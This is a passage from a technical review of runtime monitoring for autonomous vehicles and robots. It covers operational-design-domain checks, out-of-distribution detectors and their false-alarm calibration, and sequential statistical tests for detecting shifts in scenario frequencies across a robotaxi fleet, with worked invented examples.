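The researchers tested their system on a simulated road divided into cells, some with rocks or puddles, in 1,000 runs of 1,000 cells each. They do not report false or missed alarms for ODD exits, but some can be estimated from their road model. A puddle follows a clear cell 5% of the time and follows another puddle 40% of the time. The car warns when the predicted chance of a puddle two or three cells ahead exceeds 25%. Once it has learned the true probabilities, it will therefore warn after detecting one puddle. About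 57% of these warnings will be false, meaning that neither of the next two cells contains a puddle. The car will also never forecast the first puddle after a clear stretch.

In the first set of runs, every crash happened while a distracted human was driving. Raising the thresholds for road warnings and making the car take back control sooner then substantially reduced crashes and skids, because the human drove less. So an accurate warning can still make a trip more dangerous if it hands control to someone who isn't paying attention.

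### Attributes that no sensor measures

All of these designs need a signal related to the danger. A camera can detect water on the road but can't easily measure its depth, and a car may get little information about friction until its tyres start to slip. In such cases the monitor has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually changes with the one that matters.

*SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a proxy for friction. Its system combines the ODD's limits with the triggering conditions of SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), which concerns hazards that arise without a fault. One module monitors weather, another road defects, and a third checks traffic situations against traffic rules. All three send instructions to the software that plans the car's movements, which can then slow the car or change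 lanes.

The weather module estimates the depth of the water film from rain intensity and road shape, then estimates friction from that depth. Rain also shortens the range of lidar, the laser sensor the car uses to detect obstacles. The module sets a speed limit that should let the car stop within this range.

| Rain (mm/h) | Speed limit (km/h) | Estimated friction | Lidar range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
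| 0 | 60 | 0.80 | 174 |
| 2.5 | 41 | 0.41 | 90 |
| 8 | 43 | 0.38 | 105 |
| 16 | 47 | 0.35 | 120 |

Once it is raining, the permitted speed rises as the rain gets heavier, even though the estimated friction falls. This follows from a rainfall experiment in which a car 40 metres away reflected the lidar's light most weakly in light rain. The experiment used only one lidar model and one target car, so an operator should repeat it before letting vehicles speed up in heavy rain. In the simulated test, the car slowed as intended when light rain began, but Yu and colleagues do not report rates of false or missed alarms.

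A proxy can also be wrong when the sensor works. Two streets with the same rainfall and slope get the same friction estimate, even if a blocked drain has flooded one of them. The road module might miss the flood too, because it fits flat planes to the lidar's measurements and looks for points that stick out, and standing water is flat.

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) accounts for this uncertainty. For every hidden situation that could have produced its observations, it multiplies the risk by the situation's probability, and it raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Suppose a robotaxi's camera detects a sheet of water on the road. In ordinary rain, 1% of such sheets are deeper than the permitted 10 cm, but during a flood alert 30% are. With an alarm threshold of 5%, the car would respond to the same camera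 image by driving on in ordinary rain and stopping during a flood alert.

The outside alert therefore serves much of the purpose of a depth sensor. But it can arrive late, or cover a whole district when only one underpass is flooded. In ordinary rain, the car would still drive into the one sheet of water in a hundred that is too deep. Robotaxi fleets have also had trouble with flooded roads.

### Silence during the harmful shift

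The shift that put the hypothetical operator over budget involved only roadworks and unlit signals. The ODD permits both, so neither appears in the table of limits, and a monitor that checks those limits would not raise an alarm even with perfect sensors. A monitor that forecasts ODD exits would not raise one either, because the probability of leaving the ODD has not increased.

A monitor trained on failures could react to an increase in trips past unlit signals, because it predicts unsafe behaviour instead of checking whether conditions are permitted. Suppose it raises an alarm on half of all trips past unlit signals and on 1% of other trips. If trips past unlit signals rose from 2% to 10% of the total, alarms would increase from about 200 to 590 per 10,000 trips. Each alarm concerns a single trip, so the operator would notice the change only by counting alarms across the fleet.

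The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition of the ODD, as quoted by Torens and colleagues, could cover such a change because it includes the "range and distribution" of the operating parameters. Their flight test checked the ranges of altitude, speed and camera angle. It also compared image properties such as brightness with their distribution in the training data, which is a form of out-of-distribution detection. But it checked one image at a time, so a similar check on a robotaxi would not show that roadworks have become twice as common.

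## What do out-of-distribution detectors add, and what do they miss?

An ODD monitor can check only the conditions that an engineer thought to list. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector learns from examples what a system's inputs normally look like. It scores how unusual each new input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It might therefore flag an overturned lorry or a smeared camera lens that no rule covers. The brightness check on the drone images was a simple detector of this kind.

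### Scoring a single input

Many detectors work on features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image or other input. One simple score counts how many standard deviations a feature lies from its average. But as Cheng and colleagues, in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, explain, two features can each have an ordinary value and still form a very unusual pair. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of such pairs. In its squared form, the score is

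z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds the features of the new input, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ their covariances, which record how they vary together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input with the values 1.5 and 1.5 scores 2.4, while one with 1.5 and −1.5 scores 45.

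*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes several alternatives. A density score estimates how rare inputs like x were in the training data. A reconstruction score measures the error in the output of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. An ensemble score measures how much predictions differ between models trained on different samples of the same data. These differences tend to be larger where data were scarce. All of these scores can fail. For instance, a powerful autoencoder may rebuild an unfamiliar input quite accurately.

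A classifier's own confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input resembles its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. One network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better scoring formula will not stop detectors from missing some unfamiliar inputs, because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so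 their features overlapped. Similarly, a driving network trained only on lit traffic signals might compute much the same features for a dark signal as for a lamp post.

### From a score to an alarm

Engineers usually set the threshold using normal inputs held out for calibration, for example at the score that 99% of them stay below. Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many alarms, because a controller checks many inputs. At 10 frames per second, a 20-minute robotaxi trip has 12,000 frames, so the detector would raise about 120 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. To raise only one false alarm per hundred trips, it could flag only one normal frame in 1.2 million. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the alarms would come in bunches and cause fewer than 120 separate interruptions. Calibration frames also look alike, so their number overstates the evidence they provide, just as the number of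 trips through a single storm does.

It is easier to calibrate on whole trips. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which deals with two-armed robots, smooths the scores within each normal run, takes the highest, and sets the threshold from these maxima. The technique is called conformal prediction. In its standard form, an operator with n calibration trips sorts their maxima from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

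k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new normal trip then raises a false alarm with probability at most α. For α = 1%, the operator needs at least 99 trips, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score from any of them. Ten trips can't support a rate below 1 in 11.

This guarantee requires new trips to be exchangeable with the calibration trips, meaning that the trips would be equally probable in any order. Sensor drift, worn hardware or a changed environment can break that condition. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. It does not limit missed failures or alarms about unfamiliar situations that the robot would have handled.

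### Unusual inputs inside the ODD

An unusual input can still be inside the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with traffic signs. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned that sign if few training images contained it. It may also have failed to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

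The review counts all three cases as OOD, but they need different treatment. The car should not be operating among Chinese signs. More training images would help with the rare sign, and a change in the training process might help with the one the network failed to learn. A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of flagging the rare sign but will probably miss the unlearned one, which looks just like the training images.

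### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how much different monitors contribute on the same task. In this task, a neural network finds the runway in a camera image so that a landing aircraft can work out its position. The ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft position and attitude within set ranges, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 10 degrees of roll.

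The images come from LARD, a dataset generated with Google Earth Studio. Of its 12,212 training images, 64% were inside the ODD, and the researchers removed the rest. An OOD detector trained on all of them would have learned to treat some conditions outside the ODD as normal.

They compared three monitors:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted ranges.
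- The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and quantity of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The "out-of-model-scope" (OMS) monitor looks at values inside the network. It rejects an image if these fall outside the ranges recorded during correct detections.

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the network. The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or located it too imprecisely. They measured the errors each monitor caught (safety gain), the errors it missed (residual hazard) and the correctly read images it rejected (availability cost), all as shares of the test set. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

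| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and the network's output was correct for about three-quarters of those. The error rate among the accepted images was 17.7%. With the OOD monitor alone, it was 19.9%, barely better than the 20.2% expected from rejecting images at random. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught more errors only because it rejected more images.

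The OOD monitor was more useful when the researchers damaged the images with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network made errors on 82% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. But the OOD monitor also rejected nearly every image under the weakest noise, when the network was still right on two-thirds of them. With medium "frosted" blur, it caught fewer than one error in six, because most of these images stayed within the normal range on all four properties. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

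### Detecting changes over time

A learned controller's actions affect what it observes next, so a fault can appear in the sequence of observations even if each one looks normal. Hodge and colleagues distinguish sensory shifts, which change what the controller observes, from semantic shifts, which change how its surroundings respond, for example when tyres lose grip.

Some detectors summarise recent sensor readings. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) computes two numbers for each sensor channel over a short window: the average, and how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones. An older detector, DEXTER, computes 794. DEEDEE was on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong competing detectors, with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation, which matters on a vehicle with limited computing power.

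Another approach is to train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's action. A large prediction error suggests that the surroundings no longer respond as they did in training.

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They fitted each one to 30 normal episodes, then tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault, with the fault starting about a third of the way through the episode. For six of the faults, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and the average number of steps before its alarm. The count stops at 334, the end of the episode.

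| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine control | Density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Exaggerated movements | Prediction error | 0.927 | 297 |
| Gradually growing movements | Prediction error | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed observations | Prediction error | 0.697 | 323 |
| Exaggerated movements under main engine only | Prediction error | 0.636 | 334 |

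The prediction-error detector often gave faulty steps higher scores than normal ones but rarely raised an alarm in time. Its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal data, which kept false alarms low but left most faulty steps below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of the steps with exaggerated movements would also flag 17% of normal steps.

Delayed observations were hard to detect because the lander had passed through every delayed state. A camera feed that arrives half a second late likewise shows ordinary street scenes, so its density score would not be unusually high.

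A detector's measured performance also depends on which scores are used for comparison. One detector's scores tended to rise towards the end of normal episodes. Its AUROC was 0.90 when its scores after the fault were compared with earlier ones, but only 0.54 when they were compared with scores from normal episodes at the same time step. An operator should therefore compare a robotaxi's scores near the end of a trip with those at the same stage of normal trips.

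### Alarms about harmless novelty

A controller can often handle things it has never encountered, and stopping in those cases causes delays without improving safety. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, using five robot tasks that included stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing, for example, the size of the blocks. One detector measured how far each image's features lay from clusters of familiar ones. It flagged 76% of the successful runs.

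Their own system raises an alarm only if recent observations are unusual and the policy is also uncertain what to do. It measures uncertainty by sampling many possible actions and estimating their entropy. The entropy is low if the actions cluster tightly around a few clear options, even when those options are far apart, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The system caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs. Using a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate on familiar runs reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but the system then caught only 72% of failures. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, the system caught essentially every failure, but with the more sensitive threshold it also flagged 95% of successful runs.

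### Silence when familiar scenarios become common

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, showed the opposite error with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on every digit except 5 and set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images would pass. The detector flagged 80% of the 5s. They then trained a classifier on all ten digits and tested the detector on only 5s. It flagged 4% of them, about the same share as if the mix of digits had not changed.

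The invented robotaxi service also has this problem. If its training data include many unlit signals, a detector is unlikely to flag another one, whether such signals occur on 2% or 10% of trips.

Some shifts can be detected only by looking at many inputs together. Hodge and colleagues say that OOD detection has to cover shifts in aggregated data as well as single inputs, and slow changes as well as sudden ones. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal images to test a method that trains a second classifier to tell the original images from newer ones. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out images, the two populations differ. With 500 training and 500 test images from each population, the method always detected a shift towards patients with other eye diseases. For a shift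 in patients' sex, which people cannot see in such images, it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%.

An operator could also track the average OOD score across its fleet, using a statistical test to separate real changes from chance. But the operator could not tell from a change in the average which scenario class was behind it or how it affected safety. Suppose ordinary trips have an average score of 1.0 and trips in each of the other three classes average 1.5. Under the certified profile, the fleet's average is 1.10. In the city with more roadworks and failing signals, it rises to 1.17. It would also rise to 1.17 in a wet season that increased heavy rain from 12% to 26% of trips, in place of ordinary trips. Expected cost would be 0.0141 in the city, which is over the budget of 0.010, but 0.0073 in the wet season, which is within it. Dirt on the cameras could also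 raise the average to 1.17 without any change in the mix of scenarios.

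## How can a change in scenario frequencies be detected inside the operational design domain?

To find out which scenario class has become more common, an operator can count the trips in each one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, describe how to compare such counts with the mix assumed at a robot's release. For a robotaxi service, the procedure has four steps:

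1. Before launch, divide all possible trips into scenario classes so that each trip belongs to exactly one. Include an "unassessed" class for trips that fit none of the others.
2. When a trip ends, assign it to a class using its log.
3. Count the trips in each class over a window declared in advance, such as the last 1,000 trips.
4. Turn the counts into frequencies and compare them with the certified profile.

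The certified and observed frequencies have to use the same unit. If the certified profile gives shares of trips, the operator must count trips, not miles or hours, and include the uneventful ones. A trip that fits two classes could go in the one with the higher mean cost. Classifying each trip after it ends lets the operator use weather records and other data that the car didn't have on the road.

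The unassessed class needs separate treatment. If its certified frequency is zero, a single trip in that class contradicts the profile, so no statistical test is needed. Yang and colleagues say that operating in a class with no release evidence calls for a review of both the evidence and the operating domain.

### Measuring the distance between two mixes

Yang and colleagues compare the two sets of frequencies using the total variation distance:

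D = ½ Σ |q_i − p_i|

where p_i is the certified frequency of class i and q_i the observed one. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, give a practical interpretation: D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any group of classes. In the invented city with more roadworks and failing signals, D is 0.14, because those two classes together rose from 8% to 22% of trips.

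Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect of such a change with four scenario classes:

| Class | Success rate | Frequency at release | Frequency in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Aggregate success | | 0.962 | 0.9425 |

The distance is 0.20, and aggregate success falls below the service requirement of 0.95 even though nobody has changed the policy or the hardware. The distance doesn't measure risk because it doesn't depend on the success rates.

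Chance alone also produces some distance. If the invented service's true mix still matched its certified profile, the measured distance would average about 0.014 over 1,000 trips and 0.044 over 100. Dividing the trips into more classes raises this average. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine five two-way factors, such as day or night and light or heavy traffic, into 32 classes. If all 32 were equally common, 1,000 trips would give an average distance of about 0.07 without any shift. An alarm threshold therefore has to account for both the number of trips in the window and the number of classes.

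The certified profile may be uncertain too. If an evaluator found unlit signals on 20 of 1,000 trips, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues face the same problem when they measure how well a set of test scenarios represents the road, because they estimate road conditions from limited data. They start with a range of prior assumptions, update each with the observed counts, and report the distance between the test scenarios and road conditions as an interval. A wide interval means they need more road data.

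### Why repeating an ordinary test causes false alarms

The chi-squared test is a standard way to decide whether counts differ from a profile. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it reports a difference in one out of twenty cases where there is none. But that rate applies only to a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) explains that someone who repeats the test as data arrive, and stops at the first significant result, will eventually find one even if nothing has changed.

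Repeated testing raises the false positive rate considerably after only a few checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a comparison between two groups of pupils that do not really differ, with a test at the 5% level after every ten pupils per group. The simulated studies had produced a false positive in 19.5% of cases after ten checks and in 37.6% after 100. If the testing never ends, the rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

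The rolling count of unlit signals also has this weakness. Its chance of a false alarm is a little over 1% at any given moment, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 separate windows of 1,000 trips is more than 60%. Medical trials often deal with the problem by fixing the number of checks beforehand and making each one stricter, but monitoring a robotaxi fleet has no planned end.

### Evidence from a series of fair bets

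Sequential tests allow the operator to check after every trip. The simplest kind starts with a suspected new mix. For each trip, the operator divides the suspected frequency of its class by the certified frequency, and multiplies the evidence so far by the result:

E_n = (q_1/p_1) × (q_2/p_2) × … × (q_n/p_n)

Here q_n and p_n are the suspected and certified frequencies of whichever class the nth trip belongs to, and the evidence starts at 1. Each ratio is called a likelihood ratio. For the invented city, the factors are:

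| Scenario class | Certified frequency | Suspected frequency | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.825 |
| Heavy rain | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Roadworks | 0.06 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Unlit signals | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 |

The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who bets on the suspected mix. If the certified profile is still correct, the bets are fair, because the average factor is 0.80 × 0.825 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. Otherwise, stopping at £100 would yield more than £1 on average, and the game would not be fair. If an operator raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts.

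If the suspected mix is the true one, the logarithm of the evidence rises on average by the relative entropy of the two mixes:

K = Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i)

*Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) notes that this growth rate is the highest possible for such a test. The expected detection delay is therefore roughly ln(1/δ)/K.

For the invented city, K is 0.117 per trip. With δ = 0.01, the evidence has to reach 100, so the average delay is about ln(100)/0.117, or 40 trips. If the operator counts only unlit signals, K falls to 0.084 and the average delay rises to about 55 trips. The delay varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 30 trips for the four-class test. The rolling count took about 140 trips.

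The speed of detection depends on guessing the new mix correctly. Suppose roadworks double but unlit signals stay at 2%. With the factors above, each ordinary trip would reduce the evidence by 17.5%, and these reductions would outweigh the gains from the extra roadworks. The logarithm of the evidence would fall by an average of 0.027 per trip, so the monitor would probably never detect the change.

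### Long quiet periods and restarts

When there is no shift, betting on one reduces the accumulated evidence. Under the certified profile, the logarithm of the invented operator's evidence falls by about 0.08 per trip, so after 1,000 normal trips it would be near −80. If a shift began then, the monitor would have to make up that loss before it could raise an alarm, and would take about 720 trips to detect the shift instead of 40.

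CUSUM (cumulative sum), a procedure from the 1950s, resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so low evidence from before a shift can't delay detection. But with these resets, the evidence will eventually cross any threshold by chance, even if no shift occurs. CUSUM therefore can't keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below δ, and guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms. With a threshold of 100, that minimum is 100 trips, which a large fleet completes in less than an hour. A threshold of 100,000 raises the minimum to 100,000 trips and increases the detection delay to about 98 trips.

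Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the stronger guarantee by dividing the original £1 among many gamblers. A new gambler starts betting at each observation, and each holds their share in cash until their turn. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing during the quiet period, but has only a small stake and so needs more evidence to reach the threshold. They make the stakes shrink slowly from one gambler to the next, so the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. They also prove that no detector with this guarantee can avoid logarithmic growth, even if it is given both mixes in advance.

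The table applies all three methods to the invented city. It uses the stakes that Liu and colleagues propose and assumes that the operator has guessed the new mix correctly. The delays are first-order estimates, measured in trips.

| Method | False-alarm guarantee | Shift at launch | Shift after 1,000 trips | Shift after 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | At most 1% chance of any | 40 | 720 | 68,000 |
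| CUSUM, threshold 100,000 | At least 100,000 trips apart on average | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Restarts from a shared stake | At most 1% chance of any | 48 | 130 | 180 |

Monitoring without restarts is unsuitable for a service that may run normally for years. The choice between the other two depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If an engineer has to spend an hour looking at a map of roadworks, one false alarm per 100,000 trips is acceptable. If a false alarm suspends the whole fleet, the operator may prefer the stricter guarantee despite its longer delay.

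An operator without a trustworthy certified profile could compare the service with its own past. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, calculate one range of plausible values working forwards through all the data so far and another working backwards from the latest observation. They raise an alarm when the two ranges no longer overlap. Like CUSUM, the method controls the average time to a false alarm. It can detect only a change that happens during service, so it will not reveal that the certified profile was wrong from the first day.

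### When nobody knows the new mix

Lindon and Malek's test learns the new mix from the data. With four classes, it can start by treating every possible mix as equally plausible. After n trips, of which n_i belonged to class i, it predicts that the next trip will be in class i with probability

(n_i + 1)/(n + 4)

The operator divides the predicted probability of the class that occurred by that class's certified frequency, and multiplies the evidence by the result. The bets are still fair under the certified profile because each prediction uses only earlier trips. Raising an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/δ therefore gives the same guarantee as before.

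Lindon and Malek designed the test for online experiments, in which software assigns users to groups in planned proportions and a deviation usually means a bug. In one simulation, the planned split was 10%, 40% and 50%, and the actual split was 10%, 30% and 60%. The test detected the difference at the 5% level after 144 users. At a streaming company, a related test on counts of successful video starts took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices.

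The evidence eventually grows at the same rate as if the operator had known the new mix, but the early guesses delay detection. In the invented city, the delay would be about 90 trips instead of 40. If the change came after 1,000 trips at the old frequencies, the delay would be about 350 trips, because the predictions would still rely mainly on old data. Restarts shorten this delay as well. An operator who knows which shifts are likely can also start with predictions concentrated near the certified profile, which Lindon and Malek recommend when deviations are usually small.

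### Betting on ranks instead of classes

Operators who lack reliable class labels but have a score for each trip, such as an OOD score, can use conformal test martingales, which apply the same betting idea to ranks. A martingale is a mathematical model of a gambler's money in a fair game. The monitor compares each new score with a set of calibration scores and calculates a p-value, the share of all the scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. To detect unusually high scores, the monitor can bet on small p-values, for example by multiplying the evidence by 1.5 − p after each trip. If p were 0.1 every time, the evidence would pass 100 after 14 trips.

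The monitor in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid alarms about harmless shifts. The paper's hypothetical example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, who were well represented in the calibration data, the monitor gives the young calibration patients more weight and raises no alarm. It raises an alarm if most new patients are older than any in the data, or if a new microbe changes the risk at a given age. A second monitor tracks only the inputs and helps tell these cases apart.

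This adaptation could hide a change that violates a certified cost budget. The invented operator's test data included unlit signals, so the monitor could adapt to a large increase in them by reweighting. It might then raise no alarm while expected cost went over budget. An operator with such a budget should therefore respond to an alarm from the inputs-only monitor by checking the scenario mix as well as adapting.

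Another weakness of ordinary conformal monitors is that they add each new score to the calibration set. After a shift, the set fills with scores from the new conditions, which then begin to look normal. Liu and colleagues (2026) and Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the calibration set fixed. Their methods therefore have to ensure that chance errors in that set aren't mistaken for a shift.

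Liu and colleagues build on an earlier method that applies a penalty to every bet, in proportion to the uncertainty about the calibration set. The penalty reduces the gambler's money while conditions are normal, so Liu and colleagues added restarts. In a simulation with a sudden shift, the earlier method's median detection delay rose from 24 observations to 216 when 4,000 normal observations came before the shift. The new method detected 90% of such late shifts within 72 observations, while the earlier one needed 245. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the earlier one, with 1,000 calibration images. The new method has no settings to tune apart from its error rates.

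Kuang and Xia instead calculate exactly how likely each rank is, given the earlier ones. With n calibration scores, the new score at step t has rank j with probability

(1 + N_j)/(n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores with that rank. If many new scores have landed between the same two calibration scores, the gap between those two was probably wide from the start, so the next score is more likely to land there even without a shift. This removes the need for a tax, but it doesn't remove the limits of a small calibration set. Kuang and Xia prove that with a fixed calibration set, every method that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution has a ceiling on its power, however long it runs.

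Detecting the shift in the invented service would require a fairly large calibration set. If every trip in the three unusual classes scores higher than every ordinary trip, the average trip ranks at the 50th percentile under the certified profile and at the 57th in the changed city. Liu and colleagues' tax covers an uncertainty of about 14 percentile points with 100 calibration trips and 4 with 1,000, so the shift would be undetectable with the smaller set and only just detectable with the larger. Counting classes works much better here because it uses the fivefold increase in unlit signals, whereas a rank-based monitor can detect only that high scores have become more frequent.

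A bet on higher or lower scores can't detect a shift that makes both very high and very low scores more common, because the gains and losses cancel. Kuang and Xia therefore also bet on scores moving away from the middle, and split the initial stake between the two bets.

### Misclassified trips

The software that assigns trips to classes will misclassify some of them. Suppose it recognises 90% of trips past unlit signals and wrongly puts 1% of other trips in that class. If 2% of trips pass unlit signals, as in the certified profile, the software would report them on 2.8% of trips. A test against 2% would eventually raise an alarm even if the true frequency had not changed.

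The operator can prevent this by running the same software on the certification trips and using the reported frequencies as the profile. After the shift, the software would report 9.9%, and the test would compare that with 2.8%. The errors still blur the difference, so the delay from unlit signals alone would grow from about 55 trips to about 80. To estimate the true frequency f from the reported frequency r, the operator can use

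f = (r − b)/(a − b)

where a is the share of unlit-signal trips that the software recognises and b is the share of other trips that it wrongly includes. In this case f = (0.099 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.10.

The correction works only while a and b stay the same. A software update that changed either one would look like a change in the city. The operator should therefore have people check a random sample of trips from every class, including ordinary traffic, because otherwise nobody would find the unlit signals that the software missed. After an update, the operator should relabel the certification trips.

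### Seasons and shared causes

A certified profile based on a whole year averages over the seasons. If heavy rain occurs on 12% of the invented service's trips over the year but on 20% in winter, a test against the annual figure will raise an alarm within a few hundred trips every winter. The operator can instead use a separate profile for each month. The bets remain fair as long as the operator sets each trip's profile before the trip starts. But a monthly profile needs several years of data, because one January is weak evidence of how often heavy rain occurs in a typical January.

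Comparing places can also remove seasonal effects. Lindon and Malek show that if an outside influence multiplies the rate of an event by the same factor in several groups, it doesn't change the probability that the next event comes from a particular group. For example, if storms double the number of unlit signals in both halves of a city, each half's share stays the same. A monitor that tests this share would not react to such storms but would still detect a failing substation in one half. It would also miss a permanent decline of the whole power grid, so it can't replace the comparison with the certified profile.

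Correlation between trips is more dangerous, because it breaks the false-alarm guarantee. A single power cut can darken a junction that 20 robotaxis cross in one evening. The four-class test multiplies the evidence by 5 for each of these trips, so three in a row can raise an alarm at a threshold of 100, and eight would raise one at the CUSUM threshold of 100,000. Yet the operator has observed only one power cut, which the certified profile may well allow for.

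Counting independent events instead of trips is safer. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) does something similar for surveys, where answers from the same person are related, by grouping answers by respondent and running its sequential test on the groups. The robotaxi operator could record, for each district and day, whether any car met an unlit signal. Suppose this happens on 10% of district-days under normal conditions and on 40% after the shift. With δ = 0.01, detection would take about 15 district-days, or a day and a half in a city with ten districts. That is much slower than detection from 40 trips, which a fleet making 2,000 trips a day completes in half an hour. If all ten districts depend on the same power station, even the district-days aren't independent, and the operator may have to count whole days.

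### Scenarios missing from the list

The unassessed class is useful only if the software puts the right trips in it. A classifier that must choose among four known classes will assign a trip through a street carnival to one of them, probably ordinary traffic. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, by Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, instead uses a catalogue of formally described traffic situations. A runtime monitor compares the current situation with every entry and treats it as novel if none matches. The monitor records only novel situations to save storage, because a car's sensors can produce about 5 GB of data per second. Experts then examine the recordings and add new entries to the catalogue.

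Saxena and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator with three entries for a two-lane motorway. One entry requires the car to be in the right lane with no other car in range. It has no condition about pedestrians, so a pedestrian in the road ahead would not make the situation count as novel. The detector therefore depends on how well the entries are written. A situation can also match several entries, so an operator who counts with the catalogue needs an additional rule to assign each trip to one class. OOD detectors can add candidates that the catalogue misses.

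Even a perfect novelty detector finds only what has already happened. To estimate how often something entirely new will occur, the operator can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next trip will bring a type of scenario not yet seen is

N_1/n

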